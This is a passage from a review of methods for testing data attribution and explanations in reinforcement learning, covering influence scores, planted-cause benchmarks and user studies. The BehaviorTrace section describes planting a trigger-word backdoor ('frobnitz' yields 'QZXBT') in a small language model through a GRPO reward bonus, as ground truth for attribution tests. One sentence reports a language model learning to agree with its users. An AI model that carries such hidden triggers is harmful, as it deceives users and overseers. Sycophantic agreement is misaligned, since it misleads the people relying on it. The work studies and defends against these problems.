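### Following a record through later rounds

Liu and colleagues show why judging samples within one round can be misleading. In LunarLander, they removed single samples and measured the effect after different numbers of further rounds. Two samples that looked harmful in the short term helped later. For instance, a sample that steadies the lander may not help until the agent has learned to use the steadier position. They chose these two cases as illustrations, but they also found that judging samples within one round generally overrated those from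 late in an episode.

They define a record's influence as the result of leaving out one use of it:

$$\text{Influence}(z) = f\bigl(\theta_T^{-z}\bigr) - f(\theta_T)$$

$\theta_T$ is the final list of weights, and $\theta_T^{-z}$ is the list that training would have produced if one batch had lacked record $z$. Later data may change in response, so this is a recollection effect. The target $f$ is the return target with its sign reversed, using the final policy as the reference. A negative influence therefore means the agent would have done better without the record.

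Retraining for every record is impossible, so their method, RL-IF, tracks how a small shift in the weights would spread. Leaving out the record first cancels its own contribution, which shifts the weights by $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$, where $\ell$ is the training loss and $b$ is the batch size. If $\Delta_j$ is the shift after update $j$ of a later round and $\Delta_0$ is the shift at the start of that round, then

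$$\Delta_j = A_j\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0$$

$$A_j = I - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla^2\ell(\theta_{j-1},x), \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(\theta_{j-1},x)\,\nabla\log P(x \mid \theta_0)^{\top}$$

The term with $A_j$, the optimization effect, describes how later updates shrink or enlarge the shift, depending on the curvature of the loss. With a single weight, if the step size times the curvature is 0.2, a shift of 0.10 shrinks to 0.08 after one update and 0.064 after two.

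The term with $B_j$ is the sampling effect. A shift at the start of a round changes the policy that collects the data, which makes some records $x$ more likely and others less likely. This term adds the resulting change in the update. It is zero in the removed record's own round, because the agent has already collected that data.

The score is the dot product of the target's gradient and the final shift, $\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\Delta_T$. If later updates left every shift unchanged and the shifts did not affect the data the agent collected, the score would be much like a TracIn score with the target measured at the end of training. One pass backward through the training run is enough to compute the scores of all the records.

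The derivation assumes that the shift stays small and that training uses plain gradient steps, but many agents, including some in the experiments, learn with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Liu and colleagues replace PPO's clipping with a penalty on large policy changes, because the sharp cutoff in the clipped objective doesn't suit this kind of approximation.

### Comparing the scores with retraining

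Liu and colleagues ran their retraining test on two simulated robots, using 100 random subsets of the training data with 4,096 samples each. For each subset, they retrained 32 times without it, with fresh data in the second of the two rounds, and averaged the change in validation loss. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the subsets' total influence scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order.

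| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF clearly improves on TracIn, whose correlation for Ant is no larger than its standard error of 0.102, but all the correlations are low. If the scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 means that using the scores to pick the more harmful of two subsets would give the right answer about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

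Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the measurements. Large random subsets probably have similar effects, and chance variation between retraining runs makes the differences harder to detect. A researcher could estimate this noise by correlating the results of half the retraining runs with those of the other half. If the two halves agreed well, the low correlations would have to come from the scores.

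A test that held later data fixed to measure the replay effect gave better results. RL-IF's scores correlated highly with the results of retraining, and the correlation fell only slowly as the number of rounds rose from one to five. TracIn did well over one round but failed over longer periods.

### How much the sampling effect matters

In the robot tests, including the sampling effect changed the correlations by at most 0.001. Rege showed that ignoring how later data change with the policy can even reverse the sign of an influence, but that reversal needed a very large step, while the robots learned with a step size of 0.0001. The test also lasted only two rounds, so the change in policy could affect the data only once.

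Another possible reason is that Liu and colleagues approximate the sampling effect using only the action probabilities, while the full effect also includes changes in which states the agent visits. For the grid agent, this approximation would leave out the change that mattered most, because the agent's flaw survived when it stopped visiting the bottom row. The retraining runs did include changes in the states visited. The comparison therefore shows that this version of the sampling term adds little to the scores, but it does not show that changes in later data are unimportant.

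A test in FrozenLake suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues removed single records and let the later data change, again over two rounds. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.54 for TracIn, 0.46 for RL-IF with only the optimization effect, and 0.69 for RL-IF with both effects. The first two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The step size was 50 times larger than for the robots, and the loss curved much less, so later updates were less likely to dominate.

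Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on what the sampling effect can add. For a learning rate that falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the record's own, the gap between the full calculation and the one without sampling is at most

$$\bigl(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha}-1\bigr)\prod_t \lVert A_t\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

$H$ is the number of later rounds, and $\lVert A_t\rVert$ is the most the updates in round $t$ could enlarge a shift. $G$ bounds the size of the gradients, $L_{\max}$ bounds how strongly the data respond to the weights, and $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature. $\eta_0$ sets the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the factor in front is about 2.6 percent after 5 rounds and 5.8 percent after 100. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the factor is 269 percent after 5 rounds, which rules out very little.

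Even a small limit doesn't guarantee the right sign for every record, because the gap is measured relative to the largest shift that the later updates could produce, not to a particular record's score. If a record's optimization effect is close to zero, a small sampling effect can still make a helpful record harmful. Ignoring the sampling effect is thus reasonable for short windows and small steps, but these results don't justify it for a whole training run. Liu and colleagues leave open when the effect becomes dominant.

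### How weak scores can improve training

RINSE, a filter based on RL-IF, trains the agent normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls. It scores all the samples from those rounds using only the optimization effect and removes a share of the samples with negative scores. It then returns to the start of those rounds and retrains the agent on the remaining data. The table shows the data and time needed to match ordinary PPO's performance, as a percentage of what PPO needed. The single-round filter is Hu and colleagues' method.

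| Task | Data, single-round filter | Data, RINSE | Time, single-round filter | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86.3 | 74.9 | 110.2 | 103.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 57.7 | 45.4 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| LunarLander | 52.6 | 49.8 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 74.8 | 47.1 | 94.9 | 67.9 |
| Hopper | 72.2 | 63.9 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| FrozenLake | 64.2 | 53.5 | 133.4 | 116.3 |

RINSE needed the least data on every task. It was slower than ordinary PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, because scoring and retraining roughly doubled the time per round. On Ant, its best average return was 1,643, compared with 862 for the single-round filter and 734 for ordinary PPO, though RINSE's standard error was 409. Removing too many samples again hurt performance in some cases. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained without half or more of the negatively scored samples performed worse than one trained on everything.

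Scores with a correlation of about 0.2 can improve training this much because a filter makes thousands of small decisions, and it helps if it removes somewhat more harmful records than useful ones. An explanation of one failure usually names a few records, and with scores this noisy, those few could easily be the wrong ones. Better training therefore shows that the scores are informative on average, but it is weak evidence for any particular attribution.

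### Credit for training tasks

A developer may care more about which tasks taught the agent a skill than about which records did. *REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) estimates this from changes in the policy's weights. Its main test is ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to find an egg, heat it in a microwave and put it somewhere. These tasks are too hard to learn directly, so the agent practices subtasks such as opening the microwave.

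After the agent trains on a subtask, the program draws the policy as a graph. The nodes are the network's units, and the links show how much each weight changed. It also measures the agent's progress on that subtask:

$$P(\text{task}, \pi_t) = R(\text{task}, \pi_t) - R(\text{task}, \pi_{t-1})$$

Here $R$ is the expected return on the subtask before and after the policy update. A graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, learns to predict this progress from the weight changes. The program is then more likely to choose subtasks with high predicted progress for the agent to practice next, but still picks some at random. A second graph network looks for the part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction, and presents the weight changes in that part as the important ones.

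The choice of subtasks changed plausibly over training. Looking for objects and picking them up became more common early on, then less common as the agent mastered these subtasks. Cleaning, heating and examining objects became more common later.

The trained agent succeeded in 80 percent of trials, compared with 4 percent for ordinary PPO, 22 percent for the best vision-language model, and 91 percent for people. But most of the gain over ordinary PPO could come from practicing subtasks, regardless of how they were chosen. To test this, a control without the graph network would need to use the same subtasks in random order or choose them by the progress already measured, but Ao and colleagues report neither.

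The closest comparison replaced the second graph network with each of two existing explanation methods, which lowered the success rate to 64 and 52 percent. This suggests that the choice of explainer matters, although the weaker replacement kept more than 60 percent of the gain over ordinary PPO.

Ao and colleagues also tried their method with three training algorithms on six standard control tasks from OpenAI Gym. It had the higher final score in 11 of the 18 comparisons, using 10 to 20 percent fewer steps. If each comparison were a coin toss, 11 or more wins would happen about 24 percent of the time. The reduction in steps is some evidence of a benefit, but without results from several seeds it is hard to tell how much of the difference in scores is due to chance.

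The evidence that the highlighted weight changes explain the agent's success is weaker still. Ao and colleagues point out that, late in training, these changes increasingly involved units that were active when they tested the agent. But they had trained the explainer using the active units as the correct answers, so we would expect some overlap. A unit can also be active without affecting the agent's choice. They could have tested the explanation directly by undoing the highlighted weight changes in one copy of the agent and an equal number of other changes in a second copy, then checking which copy lost the skill.

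## Tests in which the true cause is known

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by planting a cause. They deliberately change the training, check that the change produces the behavior, and then see whether the method can find the change from the training records.

The agent might have learned the behavior even without the planted records. To check, researchers can retrain it without them and, as a control, retrain it separately without the same number of random records. They also need to compare the method with simple rules that use no information about the behavior. If such a rule finds the planted records just as often, the method's success is little evidence that it can trace a behavior to its cause.

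### A nonsense word with a planted answer

Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace, released in October 2026, to run such tests on language models trained with GRPO. The planted behavior is to write "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contains the nonsense word "frobnitz." The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has about 1.5 billion weights.

Reinforcement can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives, so Nautiyal first trained the model for 200 steps on ten written examples of the behavior. Nautiyal then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, each with four prompts and four responses per prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses received a bonus of 8 if they contained QZXBT. A method should find the responses that received this bonus, about 1,500 of 16,000. After training, three models with different seeds gave the planted answer to 100, 40 and 70 percent of 20 test prompts.

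The evidence that the boosted rollouts caused the behavior comes from an earlier, closely matched setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without those rollouts lowered the number of planted answers by seven, three and six out of 20 on three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change that number on any seed. On the first seed, the model still gave the planted answer about 65 percent of the time without the boosted rollouts, because of the ten written examples. The bonus therefore strengthened a behavior that the warm-up had started.

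These runs also predate the checks Nautiyal added to catch faulty training. The checks exposed one run that had silently resumed an interrupted attempt and mixed the records of both, so Nautiyal excluded it.

### High precision without finding the behavior

Nautiyal tested three gradient estimators. The first, a version of TracIn, scores a rollout by how far its gradient pushes the model toward the target. The second, GAS, compares only the directions of the gradients, so their size doesn't affect the score. The third, modeled on TRAK, gives less weight to directions that many rollouts share. A control ranked the rollouts by the size of their gradients, without using a target.

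Each method picked as many rollouts as there were boosted ones. Its precision is the share of its picks that were correct.

| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control, which used gradient size alone, did better than all three estimators on two of the three seeds. Without it, the estimators would have seemed successful, because all three did more than four times as well as chance.

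The reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose two of the four responses to a prompt receive the bonus and all four would otherwise have the same reward. The four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whether the bonus is 8 or 80. If all four receive the bonus, or none do, the group doesn't change the weights. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards. The planted bonus makes rewards unequal, so large gradients tend to occur at steps when the bonus was active, whatever behavior it rewarded.

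The estimators also gave all 16 rollouts in a step the same score. Only about half of the early rollouts were boosted, so even a perfect ranking of steps would have had a precision of 0.55 to 0.58. Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would have given a precision of 0.43 to 0.47, higher than any estimator achieved over the whole run. When Nautiyal compared the methods within those 200 steps only, all of them were within about 0.03 of chance.

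The estimators found roughly when the bonus was active but not which rollouts received it. Because they scored whole steps, they could hardly have done better, so this part of the test doesn't show that the gradients of single rollouts lack that information.

Nautiyal included a baseline modeled on Hu and colleagues' single-round method, which considers only recent rollouts. The baseline scored zero because all the boosted rollouts were early, but this is weak evidence against a method that isn't meant to cover a whole run.

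### Scores for single responses

To score responses separately, Nautiyal went back to a checkpoint saved after 100 steps. The training logs did not include the text of the original rollouts, so Nautiyal used the checkpoint to generate new ones. As a result, the test became whether a method could tell responses that contained QZXBT from responses to the same prompt that didn't. A simple text search can do this perfectly, so it should be an easy test for a method meant to trace behavior.

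The measure was the probability that a method ranks a response with the planted answer above one without it, so chance is 0.5. On seed 2, GAS scored 0.669 and gradient size 0.721. Fluency, the average log probability the model gives to the words of a response, scored 0.724 without using gradients. It also did at least as well as every gradient method on the other two seeds.

By this point in training, between 82 and 93 percent of responses contained the planted answer, so a response without it had a low probability. Any score that reflects how typical a response is will therefore seem to detect the behavior. If this explanation is right, fluency should predict the behavior less well when fewer responses contain it, and its predictions were worst for the model with 82 percent.

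Nautiyal then adjusted the scores for fluency and used a target based on two sentences that differed only in the planted word.

| Seed | GAS | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The results from seed 1 alone suggest that the direction of the gradient reveals the behavior and its size doesn't, but those from seed 0 suggest the opposite. Even for the same seed 1 checkpoint, the GAS score fell from 0.624 to 0.526 with a fresh set of responses, which is not clearly above chance. The new score is below the original confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700. Nautiyal calculated that interval by resampling one set of responses, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary with another set or another training run.

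Nautiyal decided in advance that GAS would have to clearly beat both chance and gradient size. GAS did not meet that standard on any seed.

### The signal in the planted word

Other mistakes can make a sound method look useless. A full gradient is too long to store for every response, so the program must compress it. An early version kept only the first 65,536 numbers, which covered the weights for about 43 entries in the model's vocabulary. The planted word was not among them, so no method could have found it. The corrected version adds every number in the gradient to one of 65,536 totals, with a random plus or minus sign. Unrelated numbers tend to cancel out, so the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to that of the full gradients.

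The target can also be wrong. Nautiyal built one target from the gradient for writing QZXBT at the start of a reply, but in real responses the word appeared in mid-sentence. The gradient for the planted word in those responses had almost no similarity to this target, with cosines of −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 on the three seeds (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). When the target came from places where the word occurred, the cosines rose to 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295.

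This is the study's only positive result that held on every seed. The planted word is a small part of a long text, so the signal gets lost in the gradient of the whole response. Scoring single words or passages may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts.

The model uses the same weights to read a word and to write it, which may make two gradients for the same word more alike. That can't fully explain the result, because the badly placed target used the same word but did not align. Nautiyal leaves open whether the signal would still appear for a behavior such as flattery, which isn't tied to a single word.

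The study ends with a checklist for testing attribution in reinforcement learning. A method should outperform both ranking by gradient size and ranking by fluency. Researchers should calculate the best possible score before setting a threshold, confirm that the compressed gradients cover the relevant weights, and take the target from real occurrences of the behavior. They should also repeat the test with several seeds and sets of responses.

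Nautiyal worked alone and tested only one small model, one training algorithm and one artificial trigger. The problem with gradient size depends on how GRPO scales its advantages, so it may differ in PPO. Nautiyal ran the fluency controls only on GAS. The results make it hard to accept a precision of four times chance as evidence when a study lacks these controls, but they don't rule out gradient attribution in general.

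### Tasks with known relevant features

An explanation of a single decision names features of the observation, so testing it requires knowing which features matter. One option is to plant a feature, as Greydanus and colleagues did with pixels that encoded a strong agent's move. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) does this for other kinds of models, using hidden triggers as the known answer.

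In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) doubt that the approach transfers easily to reinforcement learning. There is usually no fixed dataset to alter, and it isn't clear how an agent that makes long-term decisions should respond to an added feature.

Another option is a task so simple that its rules determine which features matter. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one called Monster-Treasure. On a four-by-four grid, the agent earns 2 for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for landing on a monster. It sees six numbers, which are its own coordinates and those of the monster and the treasure. The correct mask hides only the monster's coordinates for the treasure reward and only the treasure's for the penalty.

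Lu and colleagues compared two ways of learning such masks during training. R-Mask learns which features are enough to predict each reward. Q-Mask makes the agent forecast the return using only the features that the mask keeps. In the Atari game Gopher, R-Mask seemed better because its masks were more distinct and picked out fewer irrelevant objects. But in Monster-Treasure, Q-Mask came closer to the correct masks, with an average distance of 0.507, compared with 1.913 for R-Mask. A distance below 1 counts as good. Lu and colleagues suspect that Q-Mask has trouble with large images because they make its training unstable.

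Neither the R-Mask agent's average return nor its reward predictions would have revealed the problem. Its average return was 2, slightly above Q-Mask's 1.97. In one example, it predicted a reward of 2.00 for stepping onto the treasure and −1.90 for stepping onto the monster, both nearly correct.

However, the rules of a task show only which features an agent should use, and a trained agent may use others. R-Mask's masks limit only the inputs to the reward predictions. The forecasts used to choose the action still take in all six numbers, so even a perfect R-Mask would not prove that the agent ignores the monster when it heads for the treasure. In the small grid task, the hole is relevant, but it never moves, so the agent can learn a policy based only on its own position. An explanation that leaves out the hole would then be correct, but a test based on the rules would count it as wrong.

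Tests with known critical steps have the same limit. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses a maze in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. Its method looks for the video frames that are enough to predict the return, without data on the agent's actions. The paper compares the chosen frames with labeled critical frames. An incomplete version of the method had an F1 score of 74 percent, which combines the share of chosen frames that are correct and the share of labeled frames that the method finds. These labels suit successful episodes, because if an agent fails by never picking up the key, there is no frame of that step to label.

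### Agreement with people and agreement with the agent

Some tests take the right answer from people, as Puri and colleagues did when they used chess pieces marked by experts. Huber and colleagues point out that such a score measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the program's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such tests, uses "plausibility" for agreement with human labels and "fidelity" for agreement with a relationship built into the data. A map that correctly showed that a chess program relied on an irrelevant pawn would score lower on plausibility, even though a developer would want to know about the pawn.

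Other tests compare the explanation with the agent. The simplest version, used in *ReShap* (2026), counts how often a readable copy chooses the same action as the original:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{copy}}(s) = \pi_{\text{agent}}(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of states tested, and each term is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. A decision tree that misses only the grid agent's fatal move would still score 93 percent, because it matches the agent in 13 of 14 squares.

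Lu and colleagues use a similar score for masks, the share of decisions that stay the same when the agent sees only the masked state. A mask that hides nothing scores 100 percent. In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask scored 66 percent. Without the training terms that encourage small, distinct masks, it scored 88 percent, but its masks kept about 93 percent of the picture and so explained very little.

### Benchmarks without a known answer

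Benchmarks try to make comparisons fairer by running many methods on the same agents. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on four tasks with numerical observations, and five of those methods on two Atari games. For one pair of scores, it replaces features with zeros and counts how often the agent's action stays the same. For the other pair, it adds a little random noise to the features and measures how much the agent's output changes. The table gives results for LunarLander. "Top" features are those a method ranks as most important, and "bottom" features are those it ranks as least important.

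| Method | Same action, top zeroed (lower is better) | Same action, bottom zeroed (higher is better) | Change, noise in top (higher is better) | Change, noise in bottom (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 |

TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees, did best when features were set to zero, and TabularLIME did best when noise was added to them. SARFA, the method that best matched the chess experts, did badly here. In both tests, changing the features it ranked highest had nearly the same effect as changing those it ranked lowest, so its ranking contained little information about this agent.

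Setting a feature to zero can mislead the agent instead of just hiding the feature from it. In LunarLander, for example, a horizontal position of zero means that the craft is directly above the landing pad. Xiong and colleagues calculated each score with two definitions of a top feature, one that ignores minus signs and one that doesn't, and kept the better result. SARFA gives only positive scores, so the choice of definition could not improve its result. Xiong and colleagues also invented TabularSHAP, which won seven of the eight zeroing comparisons on the numerical tasks.

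Huber and colleagues found that the way a test hides pixels can change which saliency map scores best. They started with a fully hidden picture, revealed the most salient pixels first and measured how quickly the agent's value estimate recovered. In Pac-Man, they compared two kinds of map, one made by covering small patches of the picture in black and the other by covering them in gray. When the test hid pixels with black, the black-patch maps scored 3.08 and the gray-patch maps 0.32. When it hid them with random noise, the scores were 0.54 and 2.98. Random maps scored 0.53 with black and 0.85 with noise, so each kind of map was much better than random in one test and worse in the other.

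The other test by Huber and colleagues has a partly known answer, because a faithful map should change when they scramble the network's weights. Maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues changed too little when they scrambled the output layer, because the method's score adds up changes over all the actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action instead, the maps depended much more on the weights. Passing this test doesn't show that a map is right, but failing it is good evidence that the map misses something the network learned.

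### Written explanations tested on the agent

A newer benchmark, from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), tests the behavior of agents with known differences. It uses three agents trained in Crafter, a game of gathering resources and surviving. One earned extra reward for progress toward diamonds, another earned extra reward for a large inventory, and the third received a penalty for attacking monsters. Two of these agents can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain their actions.

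A language model writes an explanation of an agent's decision. In a separate step, the same model turns the explanation into five predictions, such as which action the agent would take if a nearby resource disappeared. A program then edits the game state, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions. When the explanations were written without any tools, 14 percent of the predictions were correct, compared with 20 percent for the best existing approach. The explanations scored close to 100 percent for fluency, so fluency did not indicate accuracy.

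Kim and colleagues' own method got 46 percent right. It breaks a draft explanation into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state, and removes those that fail. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without these tests gave 18 percent, so the improvement came from testing the agent, not from rewriting. But the method has an advantage because it uses the same kind of experiment as the benchmark. There was also no control with the same number of trials on the agent that weren't aimed at particular claims. Finally, the predictions differ between explanations, so explanations with simple claims may get easier tests.

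The researchers also showed that general knowledge can be mistaken for an explanation. On three standard datasets about people, including one on repeat offending, a language model with no access to the classifier correctly predicted the direction of its responses 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. On the repeat-offending data, the language model's score fell from 78 to 54 percent because its assumptions no longer matched the classifier.

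The Crafter benchmark doesn't test whether an explanation identifies the reward that shaped the agent, although the researchers know that reward. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), covered in the next section, tests something similar with people.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

A planted cause is usually concentrated in a few records or features, so researchers can check whether a method found it. Nautiyal chose a short window and a distinctive word for this reason. Many natural behaviors may not have such a concentrated cause. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that a language model's tendency to agree with its users came from examples spread across all the training preferences. The attribution method they tested could not filter out the behavior without removing much of the data.

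When a cause is spread across more rollouts, the effect of each one is much harder to measure. If 15,000 rollouts contribute equally to a behavior instead of 1,500, each has a tenth of the effect, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many retraining runs. Even a perfect list of the ten most influential rollouts would explain almost none of the behavior.

If a test is fair, it is reasonable to infer that a method that misses an obvious planted cause would also miss a subtle natural one. But planting a cause can itself make the test harder. In BehaviorTrace, the bonus produced the large gradients that made the control so hard to beat. Testers could learn more by planting the same behavior at several strengths, for instance by boosting 50, 5 and 0.5 percent of eligible rollouts, and recording the strength at which each method stops working.

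Some natural failures have one main cause. Xiong and colleagues used TabularSHAP on game bots that kept making an unnecessary second attack before a special move. The explanation pointed to an input that marked the special move as unavailable. Engineers traced this to code that failed to register that the bot was still on the ground after its first attack. After they fixed the bug, the bots learned the correct sequence. This confirmed the cause, which would have been known in advance if it had been planted.

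At the other extreme, the cause of the CoinRun agents' behavior was spread across all 100,000 training levels. The coin was at the far right in every level, so no single level taught the agents to ignore it, and ranking the levels by influence would have revealed little. Langosco and colleagues identified the cause by changing the coin's position. When a cause is diffuse, this kind of experiment is more promising than searching for the responsible records, though someone first has to guess which property to change.

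## Studies of whether explanations help people

An explanation that closely matches the agent may still be no use to the person reading it. Researchers check whether explanations help by showing them to people and then testing those people on a task. The choice of task determines what such a study can show.

### What each task measures

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in the field often don't test explanations on people, and that when they do, they tend to ask participants for opinions. They recommend giving participants tasks with answers that researchers can check.

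The simplest task is to predict the agent's next action. Researchers can find the right answer just by running the policy. However, participants can often guess it, and one action reveals little about an episode of thousands. Participants can also predict correctly without knowing the cause. Someone who has learned that the flawed grid agent moves up from the square beside the goal can predict its fall without knowing why it moves that way.

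Asking participants to identify the agent's goal tests their understanding of a longer stretch of behavior. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, then ask participants which goal a particular agent has. This takes more work because each goal requires training a separate agent. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal.

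Participants can also try to name a change in the situation that would make the agent act differently. This comes closer to testing whether they understand what causes the agent's actions, but it doesn't suit explanations that describe such a change, because they already contain the answer.

In the task most like debugging, participants work out what triggers an agent's bad behavior, and researchers can plant the fault in advance. When people and agents work together, researchers can instead measure how well the person performs with the agent's help, as Puri and colleagues did with chess puzzles.

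People's ratings of their own understanding or trust record only their opinions. Gyevnar and Towers still recommend collecting them alongside an objective task, because comparing the two shows whether people know how well they understand the agent. Someone who is confident but wrong can be worse off than someone who got no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a control group that gets no explanation, since people may do just as well by guessing.

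### Guessing an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues ran a goal-identification test with 100 participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. The first earned 1 for each dot it ate, the second earned 1 for each energy pill or ghost, and the third earned 0.5 for each step it survived. The fourth lost 0.5 for each step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

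Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals that agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent in a similar situation during its training
- a graph and written summary of the rewards the agent forecast for each of the next 40 steps, based on temporal reward decomposition
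- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map, which marks what made that action more attractive than the others

This gave 400 answers for each kind. In the table, "confident" combines the top two of five confidence levels, and the last column is the average rating of how well the explanation helped people understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
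|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time on average, and usually between 21 and 29 percent of the time over 400 guesses. The last two explanations therefore did no better than chance.

The result for forecast rewards came mainly from one goal. Participants were right 50.5 percent of the time when the agent was trying to die, but averaged only about 30 percent on the other three goals. Only the dying agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the minus sign alone. To tell the others apart, they had to work out from the forecasts how often each agent would earn a reward and how large it would be (survival, for example, should appear as a steady 0.5 per step), and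 most people didn't manage this.

With the next-action sentence, participants did well only on survival, which they identified correctly 46.5 percent of the time. But they chose survival for 144 of the 400 answers, so they would have been right 36 percent of the time on that goal even if they had ignored the explanations. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive or eat dots rather than die.

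The SARFA maps misled people more consistently. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent's goal was to die, for instance, people gave eating dots as its goal in 37 of 100 answers. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map works only if the objects important to the network for a goal are also the ones people consider important for it. A map could correctly mark what influenced the network and still lead people to the wrong goal.

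Only the training video let participants identify every goal more often than chance, though it worked less well when strategies overlapped. Participants correctly identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 percent of the time, but identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5 percent of the time. They mistook the dot-eater for the hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

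The study had no group without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can serve as the control. Compared with that description, the video added 24 percentage points and the forecasts added 6. The study didn't test an ordinary recording of the agent at play, which might have helped as much as a clip from its training. Towers had helped develop the two methods that scored best.

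The correct answer was the reward used in training, but the agents sometimes played badly. A participant who described an agent's behavior accurately could therefore have chosen a goal that counted as wrong.

### Why confidence didn't track accuracy

People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the videos. There, accuracy rose from 31 percent for unconfident answers to 60 percent for very confident ones, leaving out five answers at the lowest confidence level. With the next-action sentence, very confident answers were right only 21 percent of the time. People also felt they understood this sentence almost as well as the video, although they were right about half as often. They rated the forecasts lowest for understanding, but the forecasts produced the second-best accuracy.

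One likely reason is that people rate how easy an explanation is to follow. The sentence "the agent will move left" is clear, but any of the four agents might move left. People can also easily invent a story in which moving left helps the agent survive, and a good story can make them feel sure. The forecast graph is harder to read, so people may feel lost even when it rules out some of the goals.

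Towers and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, that also compared agents trained on different rewards. Participants in both also did poorly while feeling confident. People's ratings of clarity or of their own understanding are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

### Explanations that improved predictions

Other studies have found clearer benefits, usually with simpler questions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tested explanations of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game. They drew a graph by hand showing how the agent's actions affect the game. For instance, building supply depots allows more army units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. During training, their program learned the size of each effect from the agent's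 experience.

Participants could then ask why the agent took one action or didn't take another. If someone asked why it hadn't built barracks, the answer was that it needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The program found these answers by following the graph from each action to its rewards and reporting where the two paths differed.

The study divided 120 participants evenly among four conditions. After watching five clips, they predicted the agent's next action in eight new ones. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, for a maximum of 16.

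| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

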